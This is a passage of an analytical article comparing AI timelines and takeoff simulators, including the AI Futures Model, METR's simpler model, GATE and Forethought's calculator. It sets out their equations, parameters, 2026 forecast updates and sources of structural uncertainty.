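The third stage begins once AI does all the research. The group asks whether progress would then accelerate with no new chips and no further gains in coding, and calls this case a "taste-only singularity". Let $m$ be the number of doublings in taste for each doubling of effective compute. Ignoring the ultimate limits of intelligence, each doubling of research speed takes

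$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $m$ is larger than $\beta$. The ratio $m/\beta$ does the same job as the returns to research, $r$, in Forethought's calculator, though it counts only gains in taste.

The median values are 0.248 for $m$ and 0.315 for $\beta$. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, taste improves about 1.8-fold, but maintaining the same growth rate takes about 2.1 times as much research effort. Better taste alone is therefore not quite enough to maintain that rate, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The group's earlier model, which accompanied its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had a $b$ of about 0.7. With that value, if the first doubling took six months, all later doublings would take another 14 months in total.

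With Lifland's inputs, 38% of runs have $b$ below 1, and 17% have it below 0.7. A run without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because the company keeps buying chips. The median takeoff, measured here from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, is about five years.

### Sliders, checkboxes and sensitivity

The website has five main sliders for the inputs that change the results most, and an advanced section for the rest. Checkboxes in the advanced section switch off whole features to give a simpler model. An interactive diagram links each part of the model to its explanation. After each change, a remote server solves the equations in about a second. The default settings are those of one team member. In early 2026 they changed from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the change was meant to reduce public confusion.

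In the group's sensitivity analysis, the date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on three inputs: the current doubling time of the horizon, the horizon required, and how much easier each doubling gets. The last input can move the date from 2028 to 2049. If every doubling takes the same time and Kokotajlo's other settings are kept, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034. The delay shrinks to a year if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it did when companies began to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Kokotajlo doubted that this pace would last, because companies can't keep multiplying that kind of training once it takes up most of their compute.

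The length of takeoff depends most on how fast AI's taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs can stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years, including how far top researchers are ahead of median ones and how much research would slow with a tenth of the compute for experiments.

The inputs also interact. One user made horizon doublings harder and saw takeoff lengthen from 2.7 years to more than four, although the horizon affects the model only before the Automated Coder arrives. The team suspected that takeoff was slower because it started later, when the company's supply of chips was growing more slowly. They tested this by lengthening the doubling time instead, to reach almost the same start date. In both runs the Automated Coder arrived around the start of 2040 and superintelligence about four years and two months later.

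### The forecasts at release

Kokotajlo and Lifland each ran the model with their own inputs and then adjusted the result. Lifland's run gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid 2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His adjusted forecast has a 10% chance of mid 2027 or earlier and a 10% chance of 2085 or later. Kokotajlo's run gave a median of 2029, which he moved to 2030.

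Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, both thought its simulated takeoff was too slow, partly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production. In Lifland's runs, 43% of takeoffs took less than three years, and he raised this to 60%. The final medians were about two years for Lifland and one and a half for Kokotajlo, compared with five in the model.

The earlier model forecast a slightly stronger milestone, the Superhuman Coder, which is an AI as productive as a company's coders would be if each matched the company's best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. With Lifland's median inputs, that model predicted it for January 2027 if doublings got easier, or September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gives December 2031, three to five years later. The group breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

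| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for the horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest change corrects an error. If AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithms in the earlier model would improve twice as fast forever. Under the new research law, the pace doubles at first and then falls back as ideas get harder to find. With the median $\beta$ and otherwise steady growth in research, algorithms end up about nine times as efficient as they would have been without the doubling, but no longer improve any faster. The earlier program also had a bug that exaggerated how much weaker AIs sped up research. Most of the revision came from changes to the equations rather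 than news about AI, and users could not have found the problem by moving the old model's sliders.

### METR's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR talked to the team for about an hour, wrote a summary of the model and found it very complex. In February 2026 Kwa published a smaller one, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, after about 15 hours of work. It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and two equations carry the whole simulation:

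$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{\text{half}} / CS\right)^{v}}$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each remaining task gets $1/(1-f)$ times as many researchers. $C$ is compute and $CS$ is effective compute. $E_{\text{half}}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the share rises from there.

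| Input | Range or path |
|---|---|
| Improvement of software in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find, $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
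| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Under the second equation, once most tasks are automated, every eightfold increase in effective compute halves the work left for people if $1/v = 3$, which is near the middle of the range. AI therefore approaches full automation without reaching it.

Kwa dropped most of the larger model's complexity, including the time horizon and research taste, which alone accounts for about six parameters. Software efficiency enters the smaller model directly. Extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and tasks that AI can do never delay the rest. Most of these choices slow progress, and Kwa called the model deliberately conservative. One choice speeds it up, which is to combine labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, so that more of either can always make up for a shortage of the other. Lifland had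 avoided this because infinite compute would then produce infinite progress. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little in the simulation for this to matter.

### Results, and where they come from

At the median, AI does more than 99% of AI research in 2032 (the note gives both mid and late 2032). In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times what it was at the start, and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient.

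A calculation by hand comes close to the median date. If AI can do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026 and $1/v$ is 3, getting to 99% takes about 4.5 million times as much effective compute. With software improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in six years, by the start of 2032. This leaves out everything that changes the pace: ideas getting harder to find, the slowdown in chips and hiring after 2029, and the help that AI gives to research. In a typical run these seem to roughly cancel out.

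Automation also contributes less to research output than one might expect. With mid-range values, $\alpha$ is about 0.21 and $\zeta$ about 0.69. Compute grows about 1,000-fold by 2035, which multiplies research output by nearly 120. Hiring and 99% automation together give each remaining task almost 900 times as much labour, but this multiplies output only about fourfold. The combined increase is close to 500-fold, well within Kwa's range. Most of it comes from the assumption about how many chips companies will buy over nine years.

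In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, two inputs matter much more than the others: how slowly automation responds to effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Setting $\beta$ to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

That is too strong for a model with these inputs. A member of the AI Futures team called the simulation "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa replied that his own views were more uncertain. Another reader added stronger bottlenecks to the equations and found that they caused a delay of only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute mattered more, but Kwa's ranges don't test either. Kwa chose the S-shaped curve because it is the simplest one that stays between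 0 and 1.

### How many parameters are too many?

The size of the AI Futures Model had bothered readers from the start. One complained that its many parameters were "a bit overwhelming" and forced users to trust whoever had estimated them. The same reader couldn't find all the equations in one place and asked an AI to collect them. The team replied that a few inputs, covered by the main sliders, matter far more than the rest, and that users can switch off features they don't want.

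This addresses the complaint about effort well, because someone with an opinion on five inputs can safely ignore most of the others. It does less to address the complaint about trust, since the inputs that matter most include the ones with the least evidence. Nobody can check a 125-year time horizon, and switching off research taste doesn't help a user decide how fast it improves.

Kwa granted that a detailed model can be more accurate, but thought it was also more sensitive to its assumptions and easier to overfit to limited data. His main objection was to the time horizon. He thought an input as poorly defined as the change in difficulty from one doubling of the horizon to the next shouldn't be able to move a forecast by two decades. He proposed measuring *uplift* instead, which is how many times more work people get done with AI than without it.

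He gave an example of how uplift could rule out late dates. An uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 would mean, in his model, that AI could do 37.5% of research tasks. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, the curve is already steep, and AI would reach 95% at a time horizon of 14 years, long before Lifland's 125. The example rests on guesses about both years. (The team later said that its own estimate for 2026 was 1.8, not 1.6.)

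One reader objected that leaving out an uncertain input doesn't make the future less uncertain, and that precise results encourage overconfidence. Kwa accepted that his range for uplift was an educated guess, but replied that the ranges for the time horizon were too, and that companies could measure uplift. The objection was right about Kwa's February results, but uplift was still the right quantity to study next. Within six months the AI Futures team had also switched to it.

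### The updates of 2026

In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts about a year and a half earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR had revised its test, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which moves the forecast about six months earlier if the doubling time stays at four months.

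As of late November, the AI Futures Project's latest listed update was from August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe "huge weaknesses" in the time horizon and add two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. Website visitors can choose among the three. Each author gives them different weights, with the most going to uplift, one of the two additions.

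The team explains the uplift method with a three-parameter model. In this model, the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals until AI can replace the coding staff. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table repeats the calculation with other values from the update, counting from August 2026.

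| Uplift today | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | Autumn 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | Spring 2027 |

The required uplift has little effect on the result, which is an improvement on the required horizon. The result does depend heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of that differ widely. The 1.04 is the bottom of a range that METR measured in a study that probably underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees. Seven months earlier the answer had been 1.25, so the reported gain had doubled every two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was ahead of the company's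 usual trend. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, the doubling time doesn't change.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. The team extends this relationship to the revenue it expects a company to have when the company gets an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

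Overall, the new methods moved the forecasts only slightly closer. Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model's probabilities were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

Takeoff became somewhat slower because the program now accounts for the time needed to train a new AI before better algorithms take effect. The team also stated for the first time that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

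### What agreement between the models is worth

Kwa reasonably took the similar results as a sign that the larger model's conclusions hold in a simpler model. The smaller model leaves out research taste and a time horizon that rises to infinity, yet both models give dates around the early 2030s. Forecasts of this kind therefore don't depend on those two features.

The agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Kwa took his parameter ranges partly from other AI forecasting models, and his path for compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. Both models use the same research law, represent AI's abilities by effective compute alone, and have no separate input for training data. If data became scarce, both forecasts would be too early for the same reason. The dates are also less comparable than they look, because Kwa forecasts 99% automation of all AI research,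 while the Automated Coder replaces only the coding staff.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same equations, but their forecasts were two years apart. So people who put different guesses into one model can disagree more than people who put similar guesses into two different models.

The three methods in the August update have a similar problem. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave him basically the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since he hadn't calculated the dates before choosing his inputs. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and each method only sets the requirement for an Automated Coder within the same larger model. The team concedes that it may have favored its existing views without noticing, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own values for uplift.

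Better measurements of uplift would help more than another model with the same inputs, though they would shift both models' forecasts at once. In July 2026, METR (2026) converted extra code into extra research with a production function that combines code with the rest of a researcher's work. METR's interactive chart, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, shows researcher uplift of about 2.8 if AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code. If that figure measures the same thing as uplift in Kwa's model, AI could already do about 65% of AI research tasks, and the six-year calculation above would end about ten months sooner. But the chart treats all code as equally valuable, and much of the code that AI adds may be worth little. If the true uplift is lower, entering 2.8 will make both models' forecasts too early.

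## What users cannot change in each simulator

The sliders in these tools mostly adjust numbers that the designers knew were uncertain. Many disagreements between the tools come from their equations, which no slider changes. The table compares four websites with METR's smaller model, which runs in a programming notebook.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | Forethought's calculator | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
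|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the automation threshold | Comparisons with the brain | Comparisons with the brain | No threshold, since AI does all AI research from the start | Length of coding tasks, or else uplift or revenue | A guess at the share of AI research automated in January 2026 |
| Who decides investment | Preset growth rates, faster after wake-up | A planner who foresees everything | Nobody, since the chips stay fixed | A preset path for one company | A preset path |
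| How inputs limit one another in research | Scarce tasks and scarce capital hold back the total | Only money counts | More thinking can always make up for scarce compute, but less and less efficiently | Scarce compute caps what coders can add, and better research taste raises the cap | Human tasks hold back labour, but labour and compute can replace each other |
| Can AI exceed human ability? | No | No | Yes, counted as extra researchers | Yes, to superintelligence and beyond | No |
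| Delay before new AI comes into use | None | None | None, except training time in one variant | Training time | None |
| Main outputs | Automation dates, length of takeoff, world output | World output, investment, share of tasks automated | Years of AI progress that fit into one year | Dates of AI milestones, length of takeoff | Share of AI research automated, research output |

Some settings that users can change in one tool are fixed in another. A user who thinks a shortage of chips for experiments will slow research can lower a substitution parameter in the Full Takeoff Model or the AI Futures Model. Forethought's calculator and METR's model fix the same quantity in their equations, and GATE does not model experiments.

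### Where the fixed assumptions matter most

The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model define takeoff differently. In the Full Takeoff Model, it runs from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all, and the median is 3.6 years in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* and 2.9 in Davidson's summary. In the AI Futures Model, it runs from AI taking over a company's coding to superintelligence and lasts about five years. The longer figure therefore doesn't imply slower progress over the same stretch. The two figures can't be added together either, because the periods would probably overlap, with AI taking over coding well before it could do every cognitive task.

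On paper, the tools differ most in how they model investment, but none can show a crash followed by a recovery. If AI companies earned half as much as they expected next year, some investors would probably pull out, and the next generation of AI would arrive later. The Full Takeoff Model, the AI Futures Model and METR's model would keep to their preset growth paths. GATE sets investment using AI's eventual value, so the shortfall would not be new information. Even with GATE's add-on for investors' doubts, investors' beliefs change only when AI passes a supposed limit, so they can only become more optimistic.

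Leaving out the delay before people use new AI distorts the forecasts of economic growth. In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, it also makes AI arrive too early, because slow adoption would leave less money for chips.

Simulators that model AI beyond human ability need a rule for how much a smarter AI adds to research. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the effective compute used to train an AI helps research as much as doubling the number of copies twice, so a tenfold increase in effective training compute is worth a hundredfold increase in copies. They base this rate on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Neither involves AI that is better than the best people, so their calculator extends the rate far beyond the evidence. In the AI Futures Model, smarter AI instead gets more out of each experiment,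 which adding any number of ordinary coders could not achieve.

The thresholds have different weaknesses. No later result has confirmed or ruled out the comparisons with the brain. Tests of AI provide better evidence, but they become less informative as AI improves. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older time-horizon test as mostly saturated for tasks that AIs complete half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If nobody can measure the next few doublings of the time horizon, the AI Futures Model's original threshold will depend even more on guesswork.

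### One value of r, several kinds of takeoff

The default returns to software research, $r$, are 1.25 in the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, and 1.2 in Forethought's calculator. These similar values can produce very different results. The following calculation uses only the research law these models share, so it is not a run of any of the websites.

Suppose that research input grows in proportion to software efficiency, as it would if AIs did all the research and nothing else limited them. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

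$$q = 2^{\phi - \lambda} = 2^{-\lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)}$$

times as long as the one before. If $q$ is below 1, all the doublings together take $1/(1-q)$ times as long as the first. The ratio $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but $\lambda$ also affects how sharply it does so. With $\lambda = 1.25$ and $\phi = 1$, $q$ is 0.84 and the total is about 6 times the first doubling. With GATE's $\lambda$ of 0.14, $q$ is 0.98 and the total is about 52 times the first doubling.

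All the rows in this table have $r = 1.25$. The totals are multiples of the time that the first doubling takes.

| $\lambda$ | $\phi$ | $q$ | All doublings | First 13 doublings | $q$ with fixed compute | First 13 doublings with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.84 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 1.30 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 1.16 | 36 |
| 0.14 | 0.112 | 0.98 | 52 | 11.6 | 1.03 | 16 |

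The first row keeps the arithmetic simple, but a $\lambda$ above 1 means researchers help each other more than they hinder each other. The middle row uses 0.7, the playground's usual parallelisation penalty.

If the first doubling took three months, software would become infinitely efficient after 19 months in the first row and after 13 years in the last. Real software can't do that, so the first 13 doublings are a fairer comparison. They make software about 8,000 times as efficient, close to GATE's default limit. They would take 17 months in the first row and 35 in the last, still a twofold difference between users who entered the same $r$. At a constant pace they would take 39 months, so GATE's value of $\lambda$ almost removes the acceleration.

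The last two columns add a fixed stock of chips that research requires. AI labour and compute each get half the weight, so research input grows only with the square root of software efficiency. Progress slows in every row, because it accelerates on fixed compute only if the weight on labour is above $1/r$, which is 0.8 here. The order of the rows also reverses. A high $\lambda$ makes acceleration sharper when research input grows quickly, but the high $\phi$ that comes with it makes the slowdown worse when compute is short.

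This version is still fairly generous, because more labour can always make up for the missing compute. With a substitution parameter below zero, research input would level off no matter how many AIs there were. Each doubling would eventually take $2^{\phi}$ times as long as the one before, which is twice as long in the first row and 8% longer in the last row.

Users can't safely copy $r$ from one website to another, because Forethought's $r$ already includes a deduction for compute that stays fixed, while the other two tools' $r$ doesn't. If labour has half the weight, an $r$ of 1.25 in the research law corresponds to 0.625 in Forethought's calculator, which would make progress slow from the start. Entering 1.25 there without converting it gives a $q$ of about 0.96 for the first few doublings. In GATE, the research input is money, which AI can't increase in proportion to software efficiency,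 so the accelerating case doesn't arise.

The weight on labour is hard to measure, even with data from inside a company. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights, $r$ must exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate on fixed chips.

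### Does ability follow effective compute?

All five tools represent AI's abilities by effective compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that seem to challenge this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than twice the compute of the training run that GATE starts from in 2025.

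Outside estimates had typically been too high. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, had guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ for some earlier Claude models. The commenter also noted that "most" allows for the strongest models having used more, which matters because the simulators track the largest training run, not the typical one. According to the discussion, Anthropic's figure includes training after the first stage, so it isn't low because it omits later training.

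The disclosure weakens the premise less than it seems to, because the premise depends on the product of operations and efficiency, not on which one grows faster. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, training runs might grow fourfold while algorithms improve threefold, as in the "crunch time" update. Or training runs might double while algorithms improve sixfold, which is about the rate *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated. Reaching AGI takes the same time in both cases, as long as people do the research.

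But the split matters for the default inputs, because the Full Takeoff Model measures runs in FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency. A run of $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 counts as about $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP if algorithms improved threefold every year from 2020, and about $5 \times 10^{30}$ if they improved sixfold. Under Davidson's defaults, AI needs $3.7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP to do 5% of cognitive tasks, so the same run is far short of that milestone at the lower rate and just past it at the higher one.

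Faster algorithmic progress implies higher returns to research, which also changes what happens once AI takes over that research. If research input grows 2.4-fold a year, as in the "crunch time" update, sixfold annual progress implies an $r$ of about 2 instead of 1.25. At that rate of progress, algorithms would also reach GATE's software limit in about five years.

In Forethought's calculator, software accounts for half of past AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% to 80%. If the share were 80% and software had still doubled every three months, one year of overall progress would equal five doublings instead of eight. With this change, the median run gives nearly six years of progress in the first year instead of 4.4. METR's model needs the least correction. In that model, software improves fivefold a year while compute grows 2.6-fold, so software already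 accounts for 63% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

These corrections concern inputs, so Kaplan's figures are mainly evidence against the default values. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need it mainly for experiments, this supports Greenblatt's structural objection that GATE sets no compute aside for experiments.

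### Why the premise is hard to test

Effective compute rises with ability largely because of how researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, which makes it hard for effective compute to fail as a measure of ability. Ho and colleagues link many benchmarks so that AIs that took different tests can share one scale. Epoch AI combines these scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. If a new AI is much better than its training compute would suggest, this method counts its software as more efficient, which raises its effective compute.

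A better test would be to train two AIs with the same effective compute, one using old algorithms and more operations, the other using new algorithms and fewer operations. If the premise holds, both should be able to do the same work.

Kaplan explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well an AI predicts text after the first stage of training, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. Reinforcement learning teaches the AI skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so two AIs with the same loss could differ greatly in the work they can do. A single number can include the average effect of reinforcement learning, but it can't show that the training helped much more with coding than with, say, running a company.

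Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on a benchmark can represent a different-sized step at different scores. The simulators partly avoid this problem by measuring the share of tasks that AI can do, but someone must still choose the tasks and their weights. An AI that seems halfway along by one choice of tasks could be near the start by another, which makes the shape of the automation curve difficult to check. In GATE, automation rises in a straight line across the FLOP gap, and in METR's model it follows an S-shape.

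### Algorithms that help only at large scale

A reviewer of the Full Takeoff Model doubted that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later ran experiments to test this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and named GATE among the forecasts that need correcting.

Researchers started from an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removing one improvement at a time to see how much extra computation the model needed without it. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold efficiency gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements still brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

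To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, so their advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to typical 2023 training runs, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers was about 350-fold. The second scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

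The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the result depends on extending their trends to runs about a million times larger. They also don't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. The exact multiples are therefore uncertain, but the finding that transformers gain more from scale agrees with other studies, and a reversal would be surprising.

The choice of reference also affects the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each word. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The reference year in a simulator can therefore change how fast software appears to improve, as well as the units.

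Unlike the low numbers for training compute, this is evidence against the equations. If the value of an algorithm depends on scale, a simulator can't simply add separate growth rates for hardware and software. If a user tested a limit on the size of training runs, the simulators would remove the direct growth in training compute. They would still predict too small a slowdown, because they don't account for existing and new algorithms becoming less valuable when nobody can scale them up.

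The effect on a software intelligence explosion may be modest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that growing compute inflates estimates of $r$, but thinks the amount depends on how often companies measure their progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare algorithms across many years, during which training runs became much larger. A company probably compares this year's algorithms with last year's, when its runs were only about a third as large.

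Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model would have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP with the 2025 algorithms, so the 2026 algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead compares both sets of algorithms at the 2025 scale, the 2026 algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient.

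Such a difference lowers the logarithm of the yearly gain, and therefore any estimate of $r$, by about a quarter. Davidson calls the difference small, which would be true if $r$ were far above 1, but an $r$ of 1.25 would fall to 0.95, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Forethought's calculator already includes a deduction of this kind, which takes $r$ from 3 to 1.7, so subtracting another quarter would count the same problem twice. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison at equal scale, which would be far better evidence than either guess.

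### What ten thousand runs leave out

A Monte Carlo analysis varies the inputs, but every run uses the same equations. If the equations are wrong, more runs only give a more exact picture of the wrong answer. This second kind of doubt is called structural uncertainty. To include it, a forecaster would have to combine several models:

$$P(T < t) = \sum_k w_k \, P(T < t \mid M_k)$$

$T$ is the date of some milestone, $M_k$ is one model, and $w_k$ is the probability that $M_k$ is the right one to use. An ordinary Monte Carlo analysis calculates the distribution of $T$ under a single model and gives that model all the weight.

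The spread in the combined forecast has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(T) = \text{E}\left[\text{Var}(T \mid M)\right] + \text{Var}\left(\text{E}[T \mid M]\right)$$

The first is the average spread within each model, and the second comes from the distance between the models' average dates. For example, suppose two equally likely models each have a standard deviation of four years, but their average dates are ten years apart. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{16 + 25}$, or about 6.4 years, compared with four years for either model alone.

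The second part can be large in practice, as the AI Futures Project found when new equations moved its forecast by years.

Simulators also make an assumption, rarely visible to users, about whether their inputs are related. The Full Takeoff Model links related inputs, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* draws each input independently. In METR's model, 99% automation comes after 2036 only if automation responds slowly to effective compute and ideas also quickly get harder to find. If each of these conditions had a 20% chance, independent draws would produce both in 4% of runs. If they shared a cause, such as AI research being harder than it looks, both could occur in up to 20% of runs.

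Davidson and Houlden also draw $r$ and the returns to parallel labour, $p$, independently. These determine $\phi = p/r$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ranges allow $\phi$ to be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.5, although they never set a range for it directly. They discuss this choice in an appendix. They also tested two variants of the model with different equations, and the main result held in both, which is a modest check on the model's structure.

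### Putting the models side by side

Comparing models can show which assumption causes a result. With default inputs, the takeoffspeeds.com playground reaches full automation in 2040, and GATE reaches AGI in 2034. GATE's date is earlier despite inputs that should delay it. Its training requirement is somewhat higher and assumes the efficiency of 2025 algorithms, and its tasks include physical work. The most likely cause is the planner's enormous early investment, though GATE also lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

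GATE has no input for an investment path, so a user can't enter a realistic one to see how it affects the results. The effects of individual features are easier to study in the AI Futures Model, where checkboxes switch off whole features while everything else stays the same. Comparing two separate tools changes many assumptions at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in results.

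To compare the tools usefully, users would first choose one history of training compute and algorithmic progress, convert it to each tool's units, and adjust each tool's settings until it reproduced that history. They could then run the same scenario in every tool, such as one where the supply of chips stops growing in 2028. METR's model would probably show a large slowdown, because most of its growth in research output comes from chips. The AI Futures Model's result would depend on how fast AI's research taste improves, and the result from Forethought's calculator would depend on $r$. Users could use these results to decide what to measure next, which they couldn't do from knowing only that the tools agreed on a date.

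Averaging the dates is less useful, because the tools have so much in common. GATE uses Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research, and Davidson also helped design Forethought's calculator. METR's path for compute after 2030 follows the AI Futures Model. If five models have equally large errors and the correlation between any two errors is $c$, the variance of their average, relative to that of a single model, is

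$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5}c$$

Averaging the five models would cut the variance by 80% if their errors were independent, but by only 16% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. That is about the reduction you would get from averaging 1.2 independent models.

None of the five simulators includes a separate supply of training data that can run out, or an invention that suddenly makes AI far more capable at the same effective compute. The spread between their results therefore doesn't account for either possibility, and a forecaster who takes both seriously needs a wider range.

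Choosing the weights $w_k$ is the hardest part. Forecasters normally give more weight to models with a better track record, but these models have almost no track record. Ideally, METR would have tested its model on data from before 2026, but it concluded that this probably wasn't feasible, because the main effect in the model is AI automating research, and AI automated very little research before 2025.
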